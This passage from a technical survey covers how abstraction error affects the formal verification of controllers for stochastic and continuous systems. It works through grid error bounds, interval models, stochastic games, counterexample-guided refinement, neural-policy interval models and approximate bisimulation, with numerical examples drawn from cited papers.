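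Realistic densities are less smooth. In an experiment by Schmid and colleagues, a robot moves for 15 time steps in a 10 × 10 area divided into cells 0.2 wide, and its position noise has a variance of 0.025. Their formula gives an error of about 10,000 for a probability that cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about $3\times10^{15}$ cells. The formula gives such large values mainly because it applies the steepest slope of the density to the whole area, while the robot's next position almost always falls in a small part of it. Calculating $\delta$ directly, as the total variation distance between two shifted normal distributions, reduces the number of cells needed to about three billion, which is still too many for most model checkers.

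The error bound also grows as the noise gets smaller. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) notes that the bound goes to infinity as the standard deviation of the noise goes to zero. In two dimensions, halving the standard deviation of normal noise makes $K$ eight times as large. A simulated car without random disturbances has no probability density, so it needs the separate methods for deterministic dynamics.

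Schmid and colleagues compute a policy on the grid that takes the same action throughout each cell, so their $K$ compares two states under the same action. But when engineers verify an existing neural controller, $K$ must also cover changes in the controller's action within a cell, which can make $K$ enormous.

### Conditions that control long horizons

Many runs end by themselves, because the car either arrives or crashes. Let $N$ be the number of steps until the system crashes or reaches a state from which a crash is impossible. If labels mark exactly the states from which a crash is impossible, a theorem by Sofie Haesaert and colleagues, which Spork and colleagues restate, limits the error in the probability of ever crashing to

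$$\delta\cdot\mathbb{E}[N].$$

For trips that last 51 steps on average, $\delta=0.001$ gives a bound of 5.1 per cent, close to the bound with a time limit of 51. For trips that average 1,000 steps, it gives 100 per cent. Spork and colleagues show that the bound can be exact. For example, suppose that at each step a car stays in its current state with probability 0.998, arrives with probability 0.001 and crashes with probability 0.001. Its runs last 500 steps on average, and half of them end in a crash. Moving 0.0005 of the probability from crashing to arriving lowers the eventual crash probability from 0.5 to 0.25. This change of 0.25 equals the bound, 0.0005 × 500.

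The labels exclude the pair of looping and leaking states, since a crash is impossible from one and certain from the other. But recorded runs cannot establish that a crash is impossible. This requires knowing the *graph structure* of the system, meaning which transitions can occur at all, which an engineer may be able to derive from physics or the program code. *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains* (2026) identifies states that remain equivalent however the probabilities change, provided that no new transitions appear. Engineers can merge such states without knowing the probabilities. For other states, the error can still be large when the graph is known. In the example with 500 steps, the crash probability halved while the possible transitions stayed the same. Fatmi and colleagues leave the continuity of their distance under a fixed graph to future work.

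Another helpful condition is *contraction*, in which two runs that start close together and experience the same disturbances move closer at every step. If each step multiplies the distance between them by 0.9 and the grid adds at most 0.1 metres, the distance never exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 metre, however long the run. The survey of stochastic hybrid systems uses a similar condition, incremental stability, to give a bound that does not become extremely large when the noise is small. Two cars a metre apart can still be on opposite sides of a barrier, so to draw conclusions about crashes, the engineer has to enlarge the unsafe region by the possible distance and verify that the abstract model avoids the enlarged region.

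Goodall and Belardinelli instead assume that there is a horizon $H^*$ such that if an action's probability of ever causing a violation reaches the permitted level, its probability of causing one within $H^*$ steps does too. For instance, a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop will hit it within a bounded time. The model's one-step error must then be at most $\varepsilon'/H^*$, where $\varepsilon'$ is the allowed error in the violation probability. The required number of visits to each state and action grows with $(H^*/\varepsilon')^2$ and with the number of states. With $H^*=51$, $\varepsilon'=0.01$ and 1,200 states, this comes to about 30 billion visits before constants and logarithmic factors.

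The assumption is plausible for stopping distances but less so for slow leaks. With a leak of one in a million per step and a permitted level of 0.01, $H^*$ would need to be about 10,000 steps, and an engineer who set it to 51 would miss the danger. For controllers that run indefinitely, Goodall and Belardinelli also allot each step a smaller share of the permitted risk than the step before, with the shares adding up to less than the limit.

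### Separating learning error from abstraction error

In a model built from data, $\delta$ is at most the sum of the sampling error and the error from merging unlike states. If these are 0.0002 and 0.0008, they contribute about 1 and 4 percentage points to the error over 51 steps, so finer cells would reduce the error more than more runs would.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *REBA*, separate the errors in this way for a planner that has to infer a robot's position from noisy measurements. Their abstract model assigns reliable position estimates to a limited number of prototype positions. If every run is expected to end within $H$ steps, the real probability of success is at least the abstract one minus

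$$p_{\text{fail}}+2\sqrt{H\varepsilon_P}+2\sqrt{H\,L\,\varepsilon_{\text{map}}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the probability that the learning conditions do not hold, $\varepsilon_P$ is the largest total error in the learned transition probabilities, $\varepsilon_{\text{map}}$ is the largest distance between a position estimate and its prototype, and $L$ measures how quickly the dynamics change with position. The square roots make the bound weak when errors are small. For $H=51$ and $\varepsilon_P=0.002$, which corresponds to $\delta=0.001$, the learning term is 0.64. For a fixed policy, multiplying $\delta$ by the expected run length gives 0.051.

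Chen and colleagues also estimated the terms in experiments. Their worst-case scores for the probability of success were 0.62, 0.49 and 0.35 in three navigation tasks, while the robot succeeded in 19 of 20 runs in each. The measured abstraction error grew roughly in proportion to the distance from the prototypes, so halving that distance would about halve the error, whereas the theorem's bound would fall by only 29 per cent.

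Much of the remaining looseness comes from calculating one error for the whole model and adding it to the result afterwards. In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) observe that this makes the guarantees conservative, and that interval models avoid it by including the error in the transition probabilities. *Efficiency through Uncertainty* (2019) applies an interval model to a two-dimensional system with no time limit, which the grid-based tool FAUST² cannot handle. For each grid size, the largest error levelled off as the horizon grew.

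## Interval models and games that contain the true value

An *interval model* accounts for abstraction error by giving each transition a range of probabilities wide enough to cover every state in the cell. Model checking then produces a range that contains the true failure probability. The width of this range measures the semantic gap for the property being checked.

For cells $C$ and $D$ and an action $a$, the limits on the transition probability are

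$$P_L(C,a,D)=\min_{s\in C}\sum_{s'\in D}P(s,a,s')\qquad\qquad P_U(C,a,D)=\max_{s\in C}\sum_{s'\in D}P(s,a,s')$$

A weighted-average model combines the inner sums into a single number. In the ten-state cell, the interval for a crash runs from 0 in the harmless states to 0.5 in the blind spot, and the interval for the goal runs from 0.5 to 1.

The model checker works backwards from the crash as before, but in each round it uses the most dangerous distribution that the intervals permit. It first gives every successor cell its lower limit. It then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous successor until it reaches its upper limit, moves on to the next most dangerous, and stops when the total is 1. In the ten-state cell, the goal starts with 0.5 and the crash with 0, and the remaining 0.5 goes to the crash, so the largest failure probability is 0.5. Assigning the remaining probability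 to the safest successor first gives the smallest failure probability, 0.

### Averages, intervals and games

Schmidt and colleagues compare three ways to merge the same cells: a weighted average, an interval model and a *stochastic game*. In the game, an opponent picks a concrete state each time the system enters a cell, and the system then moves according to that state's transition probabilities. Solving the game gives an upper limit on the probability of failure when the opponent tries to cause a failure, and a lower limit when the opponent tries to prevent one.

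| Merge | What the ten-state cell stores | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | one distribution: 0.95 goal, 0.05 crash | 0.05 |
| Interval model | goal 0.5 to 1, crash 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Game | two distributions: (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0 to 0.5 |

Intervals and games give the same result here because the cell has only two successors. With more successors, intervals can permit combinations of probabilities that no concrete state has. Suppose a cell holds two states on a bridge. From one, the car hits the left barrier with probability 0.2 and otherwise ends up safely in the left lane. From the other, it hits the right barrier with probability 0.2 and otherwise ends up safely in the right lane. The failure probability is therefore 0.2 from either state. If the two barriers and the two lanes are four separate cells, each barrier has the interval 0 to 0.2 and each lane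 0 to 0.8. The interval model then permits a distribution that hits both barriers with probability 0.2 each, and another that hits neither, so it bounds the failure probability between 0 and 0.4. The game gives exactly 0.2 because its opponent must pick one of the two states.

Games have a second advantage over interval models when the controller is not fixed. The opponent picks the concrete state before the agent acts, so the agent can respond to that state, as a real controller would, whereas in an interval model the agent knows only the cell.

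### The true value lies within the limits

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for every concrete state in every cell, the true value lies between the worst-case and best-case values of the interval model, and also between those of the game. "Value" here means the largest or smallest probability of reaching a target over all policies. With a fixed controller there is only one policy, so the bounds apply to its actual failure probability.

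The argument is by induction on the number of steps. Suppose the limits hold for the remaining $k-1$ steps from every cell. For each concrete state, the interval model includes the state's actual next-step distribution over cells, and the opponent in the game can choose that distribution too. The danger of the real behaviour therefore lies between that of the least and most dangerous permitted choices, so the limits also hold for $k$ steps.

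No such theorem holds for the weighted average. The paper's counterexample has a state $s_0$ from which the largest probability of reaching a target $s_2$ is 0.6, by taking action $a$ and then action $b$. The following transition probabilities reproduce its results:

| State | Action $a$ | Action $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | to $s_1$ | 0.4 to $s_2$, 0.6 to $s_3$ |
| $s_1$ | stays | 0.6 to $s_2$, 0.4 to $s_3$ |
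| $s_3$ (dead end) | stays | stays |

Merging $s_0$ and $s_1$ with equal weights gives action $b$ a probability of (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.5 of reaching the target. Action $a$ no longer helps, because it leads from the merged cell back to the same cell. The abstract maximum is therefore 0.5, which is below the true maximum.

Adding $s_3$ to the cell reduces the chance of success in one step to (0.4 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 1/3. However, a failed attempt now leads back into the cell, where the agent can try again, so repeating $b$ forever reaches the target with probability 1 in the abstract model. In the concrete system, the agent stays in $s_3$ forever after a failed attempt.

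| Merged states | True maximum from $s_0$ | Weighted average | Interval model | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0,s_1$ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| $s_0,s_1,s_3$ | 0.6 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

If $s_2$ is a crash, the first average understates the danger and the second overstates it, and neither reveals the error. The interval from 0 to 1 gives no information about the crash, but it does show that the cells are too coarse.

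### Results on standard benchmarks

Schmidt and colleagues tested all three merges on grid worlds, communication protocols and a resource scheduler, whose smallest versions had about 1,000 to 47,000 states. They chose the cells by looking for "causes", minimal sets of conditions on the state variables that guarantee a certain range of values. In the taxi problem, one cause might be that the battery is not empty and the taxi is in the corner with the charging station.

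The simplest version of the method, which computes one set of causes, kept less than 20 per cent of the states on 13 of 14 benchmarks. A version that repeats the search on successive slices of the state space produced larger models but narrower intervals. When this version used games, its intervals were narrow on 10 of the 14 benchmarks, and its policies were good on 5.

All three merges use the same cells, so they have the same compression ratio but differ in the width of the result. The interval models had a width of 1 on about half the benchmarks, so their guarantee ruled nothing out there. Games gave narrower bounds in about two thirds of the experiments, and often a width of 0.

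The paper measures policy quality by applying the abstract model's best policy to the concrete system and scoring it from 0 (optimal) to 1 (worst possible). Weighted averages produced nearly perfect policies in almost half of the 44 experiments and reasonable ones in about 35, but in the rest they could be badly wrong without any warning. Interval models and games often had similar policy quality, with games slightly ahead. These results support using weighted averages to find a controller quickly, but they don't justify trusting the probabilities those averages predict.

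The method is not yet practical for large systems, because it has to solve the concrete model before it can find the causes, and some searches had not finished after 12 hours. Reusing causes from a small version of a problem avoids this. It reduced the larger versions to less than 20 per cent of their states too, but some of the resulting policies were as bad as possible.

### What the width measures

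Let $p^-$ and $p^+$ be the limits on the failure probability for the cell in which a run starts. If a requirement allows at most $\ell$, there are three possible outcomes:

- If $p^+\le\ell$, every state in the cell meets the requirement.
- If $p^->\ell$, every state in the cell violates it.
- Otherwise, the abstract model does not settle the question.

The ten-state cell passes with a limit of 0.6. With a limit of 0.3, the result is inconclusive, which is correct because nine of the states meet the requirement and the tenth, the blind spot, does not.

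The width $p^+-p^-$ also limits the error of any single estimate taken from the interval, and the midpoint is wrong by at most half the width. For the ten-state cell, the midpoint of 0.25 is wrong by 0.25 at every state, while the equal-weight average of 0.05 is wrong by 0.45 at the blind spot. The interval does not depend on how the states are weighted or how often they are visited. Adding 90 harmless states to the cell shrinks the average error but leaves the interval at 0 to 0.5.

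This guarantee requires limits that hold for every state in the cell. If an engineer takes the minimum and maximum over recorded states and no run has reached the blind spot, the interval shrinks to 0, and the result is as misleading as an average. Limits estimated from samples therefore need a margin for states the samples may have missed.

A wide interval can have two causes. The states in the cell may really differ, as they do in the ten-state cell, or the abstract model may permit behaviour that the concrete system does not have. In the second case, even a perfectly safe system can have an upper limit of 1, so a wide interval is evidence about the abstraction rather than the system's safety. For example, suppose a car always enters a bend in a slow state $q$, from which it never crashes. If $q$ shares a cell with a fast state $r$ from which a crash is certain, the abstract model gives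 the interval $[0, 1]$ for the failure probability, even though the car never reaches $r$.

Impossible behaviour can also accumulate over time. Suppose a car that leaves the ten-state cell without crashing returns to $s_1$ instead of reaching the goal. A car that starts in the blind spot crashes with probability 0.5 on the first step, and if it survives, it stays among the harmless states forever. In the abstract model, the opponent can put the car back in the blind spot at every step, so the upper limit after $k$ steps is $1-0.5^k$. This is 0.999 after ten steps, although the true probability never exceeds 0.5. Games have the same problem, because the opponent makes a new choice on every visit. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes similar growth in methods that track the set of states a neural controller can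 reach. Splitting that set reduces the growth, but the number of pieces then limits how large a system these methods can handle.

Open choices in the concrete system also widen the interval. If the behaviour of other traffic is unknown, a car may have a failure probability near 0 with cooperative drivers and near 1 with hostile ones. A model that treats the drivers' choices and the choice of concrete state alike gives a single range of 0 to 1, which looks like the result of a very coarse abstraction. *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) assigns the two kinds of choice to different players. The game gives separate bounds for the smallest and the largest probability, for instance 0 to 0.01 with cooperative drivers and 0.95 to 1 with hostile ones. These narrow ranges show that the abstraction is accurate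 and that the uncertainty comes from the traffic.

### Interval models for neural policies

To build an interval model of a neural controller, an engineer needs bounds on the network's output that hold throughout a cell. In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) developed a way to compute these bounds for networks that choose at random among a few actions. Their method assumes that the engineer has a model of the environment and that each action has a definite result, so all the randomness comes from the network. The method computes an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps.

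The cells are *polyhedra*, regions with flat sides, such as rectangles or octagons. The last layer of the network produces a score $z_j$ for each action, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

For each action, solving two optimisation problems gives the smallest and largest score that any state in the cell can produce. These problems are *mixed-integer linear programs*, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each hidden neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and a 0-or-1 variable records which case applies.

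The upper limit on an action's probability is calculated from its highest score and the lowest scores of the other actions, and the lower limit from its lowest score and their highest scores. For example, if the score for braking lies between 1 and 2 and the score for coasting between 0 and 1, the probability of braking is at most $e^2/(e^2+e^0)\approx0.88$ and at least $e^1/(e^1+e^1)=0.5$. The printed formula uses one minus the lowest score for the other actions, which is presumably a misprint because it would not give a valid limit in general. Even the correct limits can be too wide, because the extreme scores may belong to different states.

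The next step is to compute, for each action, a polyhedron that contains every state the action can lead to from the cell. These polyhedra become the successor cells, and the limits on the action probabilities become the intervals on the transitions. The process repeats from the new cells until it reaches the time limit.

If the limits for any action differ by more than a chosen threshold, the method splits the cell. It samples 1,000 states, finds the action whose probability varies most, and cuts the cell where this best separates high from low probabilities. It repeats this until the limits for every action are within the threshold. Sampling also saves time, because if the sampled probabilities for an action already differ by more than the threshold, the method can split the cell without computing the exact limits.

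An extended version of PRISM then computes the largest failure probability over all choices of piece within a cell and all probabilities within the intervals. Bacci and Parker proved that the real failure probability can't be higher. Their printed proof sets every transition probability to its upper limit, but those limits may add up to more than 1. The proof works if it instead uses the concrete state's own action probabilities, which always lie within the intervals.

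The smallest failure probability in the model is not a valid lower limit on the real system's. One reason is that a cell counts as unsafe if any of its states is unsafe, so a failure can occur in the model where the real system has none. The method can therefore prove that a controller is safe enough, but not that it is too dangerous.

The experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons on three tasks: keeping a ball bouncing with a paddle, driving a car without overtaking the one ahead, and balancing a pendulum upright. To save time, some runs merged a new cell into an earlier one that contained it. The table shows selected results.

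| Task and time limit | Cell shape | Threshold | Merges contained cells | Abstract states | Upper limit on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 20 steps | Rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
| | Octagons | 0.1 | yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| | Rectangles | 0.1 | no | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | Rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| | Octagons | 0.5 | yes | 3,063 | 0.12 | 30 |
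| | Rectangles | 0.33 | yes | 10,702 | 0.084 | 85 |
| | Octagons | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum, 6 steps | Rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 |

Verification with octagons proved that the ball controller never fails within 20 steps, but verification with rectangles gave an upper limit of 0.63 on the probability of failure. Some of the rectangles were so large that they contained most of the other states the ball visited and overlapped the unsafe region. In cruise control, smaller and better-fitting cells reduced the limit from 0.62 to 0.031. Both limits are valid for the same controller, so its true probability of failure is at most 0.031, and at least 0.59 of the original 0.62 came from the abstraction. The method gives no lower limit, so it is unknown how much of the remaining 0.031 is real risk.

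More flexible shapes did not always help. In cruise control at the threshold of 0.33, polyhedra with sides chosen to follow the network's decision boundary gave a limit of 0.47, compared with 0.078 for octagons. Contained cells were merged in both cases. Bacci and Parker suspect that the polyhedra grouped large areas that eventually overlapped with the unsafe region.

The time limits in the table are typically the longest that the method could handle within three hours. Seven steps is far short of the 51 in Nie and colleagues' cruise-control task, even though the networks were smaller. Building the model took much longer than solving it. For the pendulum, runs with smaller thresholds or other shapes timed out.

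A controller that always chooses the same action in a given state has action probabilities of 0 or 1, so any cell that crosses the line between "brake" and "keep going" has an interval of 0 to 1, however small the cell is. In earlier work on such controllers, Bacci and Parker used an ordinary MDP as the abstract model and left the choice of action open wherever a cell contained both actions.

### Refinement guided by counterexamples

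Bacci and Parker's method splits a cell wherever the network's behaviour varies, even if the variation has no effect on safety. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* splits only cells that affect the answer. Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced it in 2000 for systems without probabilities, and it works as a loop:

1. Build a coarse sound abstraction and check the property.
2. If the property holds, stop, because it also holds for the concrete system.
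3. If it fails, take a run of the abstract model that violates it (a *counterexample*) and check whether the concrete system can follow the same run.
4. If it can, the controller has a real fault. If not, the counterexample is *spurious*, so split the cell that made it possible and start again.

The car in the bend gives a spurious counterexample. The abstract run enters the cell in the slow state $q$ and then crashes, which is possible only from the fast state $r$. The concrete system can follow this run only as far as the cell. Separating $q$ from $r$ removes the run and proves the car safe.

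A single run is usually not enough to show that a failure probability exceeds the allowed limit, because that probability may be the sum of the probabilities of thousands of runs, each very unlikely. Kattenbelt and colleagues therefore use the difference between the game's lower and upper bounds to decide when and where to refine the abstraction. If the bounds are close enough, refinement stops. Otherwise, the choices that produce the bounds show which cells are responsible for the difference.

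*MeGARA* (2014) applies this idea to systems that also have random waiting times. If the lower and upper limits differ, the choices behind them must differ in at least one cell. Such a cell is a candidate for splitting if the system can reach it under one of the two sets of choices and the limits there differ by more than a tolerance. Storm, a model checker similar to PRISM, has a built-in refinement loop of this kind that starts from the coarsest division the property allows, as *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes.

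In the ten-state cell, the opponent picks the blind spot for the upper limit and a harmless state for the lower one. Splitting the cell to separate these two states gives the blind spot its own cell, which makes the result exact. One round of refinement is enough to produce this split, however rarely the car visits the blind spot.

The loop always ends for a finite system, since in the worst case it splits every cell into single states. For a continuous system, it is not guaranteed to end, and the model can grow too large to check. The limits found by then are still valid but may be too wide to settle the question.

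### Tighter models than plain intervals

Gracia and Lahijanian narrow the result without splitting cells, by removing some of the impossible distributions that plain intervals permit. Their systems have a known random disturbance, such as wind or friction. They divide the disturbances into pieces with known probabilities and calculate where each piece can take the system from a given cell. The lower limit on the probability of reaching a successor cell is the total probability of the pieces that certainly lead there, and the upper limit is the total for all pieces that might.

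In their example, the disturbance has five pieces with probability 0.2 each, and there are six successor cells. The first piece leads to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which leads to cell 5 or 6. No piece is certain to lead to a particular cell, so all the lower limits are 0. The upper limits are 0.2 for cells 1 and 6 and 0.4 for the others. Suppose cells 2 and 3 are crashes. Plain intervals allow a probability of 0.4 for each, or 0.8 in total. However, only the first three pieces can lead to either cell, so the true probability of a crash is at most 0.6.

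The paper compares plain intervals with three other models:

- A *two-layer* model adds limits for groups of cells that don't overlap, such as 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. In the example, it still permits 0.8, because the two crash cells are in different groups.
- A *multi-interval* model allows overlapping groups. A limit on cells 2 and 3 together reduces the result to 0.6.
- A *set-valued* model assigns each piece's exact probability to the set of cells it can reach, and an opponent then picks a cell from the set. This also gives 0.6.

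The set-valued model is simple to solve. Let $\mathcal{D}(C,a,c)$ be the set of cells that piece $c$ can reach from cell $C$ under action $a$, and let $P(c)$ be the probability of that piece. For a fixed controller, the largest failure probability within $k$ steps is

$$p_k^+(C)=\sum_c P(c)\max_{D\in\mathcal{D}(C,a,c)}p_{k-1}^+(D).$$

Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lower limit. Gracia and Lahijanian proved that the set-valued model is at least as tight as a multi-interval model with the same cells and pieces, whichever groups the multi-interval model uses.

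The table shows some of their results. In the four-room task, they verified a given temperature controller over 15 steps. In the other two tasks, they searched for a controller that steers a small vehicle to a target area while avoiding obstacles. The width is the average difference between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success, and the time includes building and solving the model.

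| Task | Model | Average width | Minutes | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, 20,737 cells | Interval | 0.150 | 1.9 | 0.20 |
| | Two-layer | 0.150 | 3.3 | 0.21 |
| | Multi-interval | 0.102 | 149.5 | 0.83 |
| | Set-valued | 0.021 | 7.4 | 0.54 |
| Vehicle in 2 dimensions, 5,626 cells | Interval | 0.048 | 19.3 | 0.58 |
| | Two-layer | 0.035 | 61.7 | 0.63 |
| | Multi-interval | 0.023 | 68.2 | 0.86 |
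| | Set-valued | 0.020 | 5.1 | 0.21 |
| Vehicle in 3 dimensions, 27,001 cells | Interval | 0.497 | 13.3 | 0.55 |
| | Two-layer | 0.490 | 34.6 | 0.56 |
| | Multi-interval | timed out | over 360 | 1.87 |
| | Set-valued | 0.260 | 27.9 | 0.96 |

With four rooms, the set-valued model reduced the average width by a factor of seven. In simulations from 100 starting cells, with 1,000 runs each, the estimated probability of staying within the safe temperatures was 1.000. The plain interval model could guarantee only 0.857 on average, compared with 0.975 for the set-valued model. The abstraction therefore caused most of the apparent risk in the interval model. The set-valued model's advantage also grew with the number of rooms. From two rooms to four, the average width rose from 0.031 to 0.150 with plain intervals, but only from 0.013 to 0.021 with set-valued transitions.

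In the three-dimensional vehicle task, even the set-valued model left an average width of 0.26. The width depended partly on how finely the disturbance was divided, since using 101 pieces instead of 37 reduced it from 0.56 to 0.26 with the same cells. More pieces take more time and memory, and the sets of reachable cells grow quickly with the number of dimensions. With four rooms, the set-valued model already needed nearly three times as much memory as plain intervals.

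These gains depend on knowing the dynamics and the distribution of the disturbance. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri and Soudjani, 2026) addresses the case where both have to come from data. It exploits the structure of the state variables and reports guaranteed success probabilities up to 25 percentage points higher than an ordinary interval model's, with up to 23 times less memory.

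## Error bounds for continuous dynamics

The grid-based bounds on failure probability grow without limit as random noise shrinks, so they are useless for a car or an aircraft that moves according to differential equations with no noise. Verifying such a system means determining which states it can reach. The semantic gap can then be either a distance, which is how far a trajectory of the abstract model can stray from the real one, or a *surplus*, which is the set of states that the abstract model can reach but the concrete system cannot. Both depend on how much error each step adds and on whether the dynamics shrink or stretch the errors from earlier steps.

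### Approximate bisimulation for control systems

A differential equation $\dot x=f(x,u)$ gives the rate at which the state $x$ changes under an input $u$, such as a steering angle. To get a model with separate steps, engineers look at the state every $\tau$ seconds and hold the input constant in between. *Approximate bisimulation*, which Antoine Girard and George Pappas introduced in 2007, compares this sampled system with an abstract model by distance. It is a relation between concrete states $x$ and abstract states $q$, with a precision $\varepsilon$. Every related pair must meet three conditions:

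1. The distance between $x$ and $q$ is at most $\varepsilon$.
2. For every move from $x$ to a state $x'$, the abstract model has a move from $q$ under the same input to a state $q'$ that is related to $x'$.
3. The same holds with the two systems exchanged.

The conditions apply again to $x'$ and $q'$, so the two systems can stay within $\varepsilon$ of each other forever. The tolerance here is in metres or degrees, rather than in probabilities as in the probabilistic version. If the abstract model never comes within $\varepsilon$ of an obstacle, the car never touches the obstacle at a sampling time. The third condition also makes it possible to prove that the car is unsafe, because if the abstract model gets more than $\varepsilon$ inside the obstacle, some run of the real car hits it. The relation does not cover the motion between samples, which needs a further margin of at most the top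 speed times $\tau$.

### Cell size, time step and stability

The abstract model is a grid in which each point represents the cell around it. To find the transitions from a grid point $q$, an engineer computes the state that the real dynamics reach from $q$ after $\tau$ seconds and rounds it to the nearest grid point. Let $\eta$ be the largest distance that rounding can move a state.

Rounding errors stay small if the system is incrementally stable, a form of the contraction that limited grid errors over long horizons. Suppose the distance between two trajectories with the same inputs shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\kappa\tau}$ in each step, where $\kappa$ is the contraction rate. If $x$ and $q$ are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, one step brings them to within $e^{-\kappa\tau}\varepsilon$, and rounding adds at most $\eta$. The distance therefore never exceeds $\varepsilon$ if

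$$e^{-\kappa\tau}\varepsilon+\eta\le\varepsilon,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \eta\le(1-e^{-\kappa\tau})\,\varepsilon.$$

This is the argument that bounded the error in discounted values, with contraction in place of the discount factor. Girard, Pola and Tabuada (2008), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems*, prove a more general version. They measure the separation of two states with a *Lyapunov function* $V(x,y)$, which falls at rate $\kappa$ along every pair of trajectories, and require

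$$\eta\le\min\Big\{\gamma^{-1}\big((1-e^{-\kappa\tau})\,\underline\alpha(\varepsilon)\big),\ \overline\alpha^{-1}\big(\underline\alpha(\varepsilon)\big)\Big\}.$$

The functions $\underline\alpha$ and $\overline\alpha$ bound $V$ from below and above in terms of ordinary distance, and $\gamma$ limits how much $V$ changes when one of the two states moves. If $V$ is the distance itself, all three functions return their input unchanged, and the condition reduces to the simple one.

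With a contraction rate of 1, a time step of 0.1 and a precision of 0.1, the limit on $\eta$ is $(1-e^{-0.1})\times0.1\approx0.0095$. Since $\eta$ is the distance from the centre of a cell to its furthest point, a cell in one dimension can be $2\eta$ wide, about 0.019. In $n$ dimensions the corners are furthest from the centre, so the grid spacing is $2\eta/\sqrt n$. A region with sides of length 1 then needs 53 cells in one dimension, about 5,500 in two and about 120 million in four.

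A shorter time step requires smaller cells. With a step of 0.01, the cells can be only about 0.002 wide, because the model rounds ten times as often and the system contracts less between roundings. Weak stability also requires smaller cells. Girard and colleagues apply their theorem to a voltage converter with a contraction rate of 0.014 and a step of 0.5, which requires $\eta\le\varepsilon/145$. A grid with $\eta\approx0.018$ gave a precision of 2.6, but the task was to keep one variable within a range 0.4 wide. They say this model has no practical use.

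The guarantee also depends on a correct contraction rate. In *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007) abstract a pendulum using a grid of 25 points spaced 0.4 apart and a time step of 2 seconds. Their condition requires that the distance remaining after one step, the rounding error of 0.2 and a small term for rounded inputs add up to no more than the precision of 0.25. They calculate that about a tenth of any initial distance remains after 2 seconds. With their constants, however, the difference $d$ between two small swings satisfies $\ddot d+6\dot d+1.96\,d=0$. The slow solution decays like $e^{-0.35t}$, so about half of the distance remains. Half of 0.25 is 0.125, and adding the rounding error gives 0.325, so the grid does not meet the condition. The general theorem is unaffected, but a precision of 0.25 would require a grid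 spacing of less than half the one used. A simulated run stayed within 0.25 at every sampling time, so it did not reveal the mistake.

The theorem compares the two systems under the same inputs, but a neural controller computes the control input from the state, so it may act differently at $x$ and at the nearby grid point $q$. One remedy is to verify the abstract model for every input sequence, which covers the network but also includes sequences that no sensible controller would produce. The other is to prove contraction for the closed loop, including the network, but this can fail wherever a small change in the state switches the output from "keep going" to "brake".

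Rapid switching can destabilise a system that is stable under each action alone. For that case, Girard and colleagues require a minimum time between switches, which a network meets only if engineers enforce it. A control strategy based on ordinary approximate bisimulation may not carry over to a system subject to disturbances such as wind, so *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems* (2007) extends the approach to such systems.

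### What happens without stability

If nearby trajectories move apart, a useful abstract model of this kind may not exist. Pola and colleagues prove that the system $\dot x=x$ has no approximately bisimilar model with a countable set of states, whatever the precision. There are uncountably many starting points, so at least two must share an abstract state. The distance between their trajectories grows by a factor of $e^\tau$ per step until no abstract state can be within $\varepsilon$ of both.

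With the cells and time step from the earlier example, the error bound for this system passes 0.1 at the seventh step and reaches almost 15 after five seconds. A grid can still be accurate enough if the time limit is short. In the intermediate case, trajectories neither converge nor separate, as with the distance a car has travelled at a given speed. Rounding errors then add up, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps.

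### Surplus in the reachable set

Reachability analysis works without a stability assumption. It starts with the set of possible initial states and computes, step by step, a set that contains every state the system can reach. As with any sound abstraction, if this set is safe, so is the system. But the set may also contain states the system cannot reach, and if any of these are unsafe, the analysis cannot determine whether the system is safe.

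Some of the surplus arises within a single step, when a method computes the ranges of the state and the action separately. Suppose a car's offset from the lane centre changes from $x$ to $x+u$, and the controller chooses $u=-0.5x$. A car between 0.8 and 1.0 metres from the centre will next be between 0.4 and 0.5. A method that combines the separate ranges, 0.8 to 1.0 for $x$ and −0.5 to −0.4 for $u$, gets a range from 0.3 to 0.6, which is three times as wide. This range includes the result for a car at 0.8 that receives the correction meant for a car at 1.0. If the method starts with offsets from −1 to 1 and never splits the range, its range after ten steps is −58 to 58, while the real car is within a millimetre of the centre.

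The rest of the error comes from rounding up to whole cells. If the computed set overlaps a cell even slightly, the abstract model includes the entire cell, and the next step starts from all of it. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, call the two kinds of error *one-step error* and *multi-step error*. They reduce the one-step error by analysing the network and the dynamics together, which preserves the link between state and action, and the multi-step error by combining several control steps into one large network and rounding to cells only at the end.

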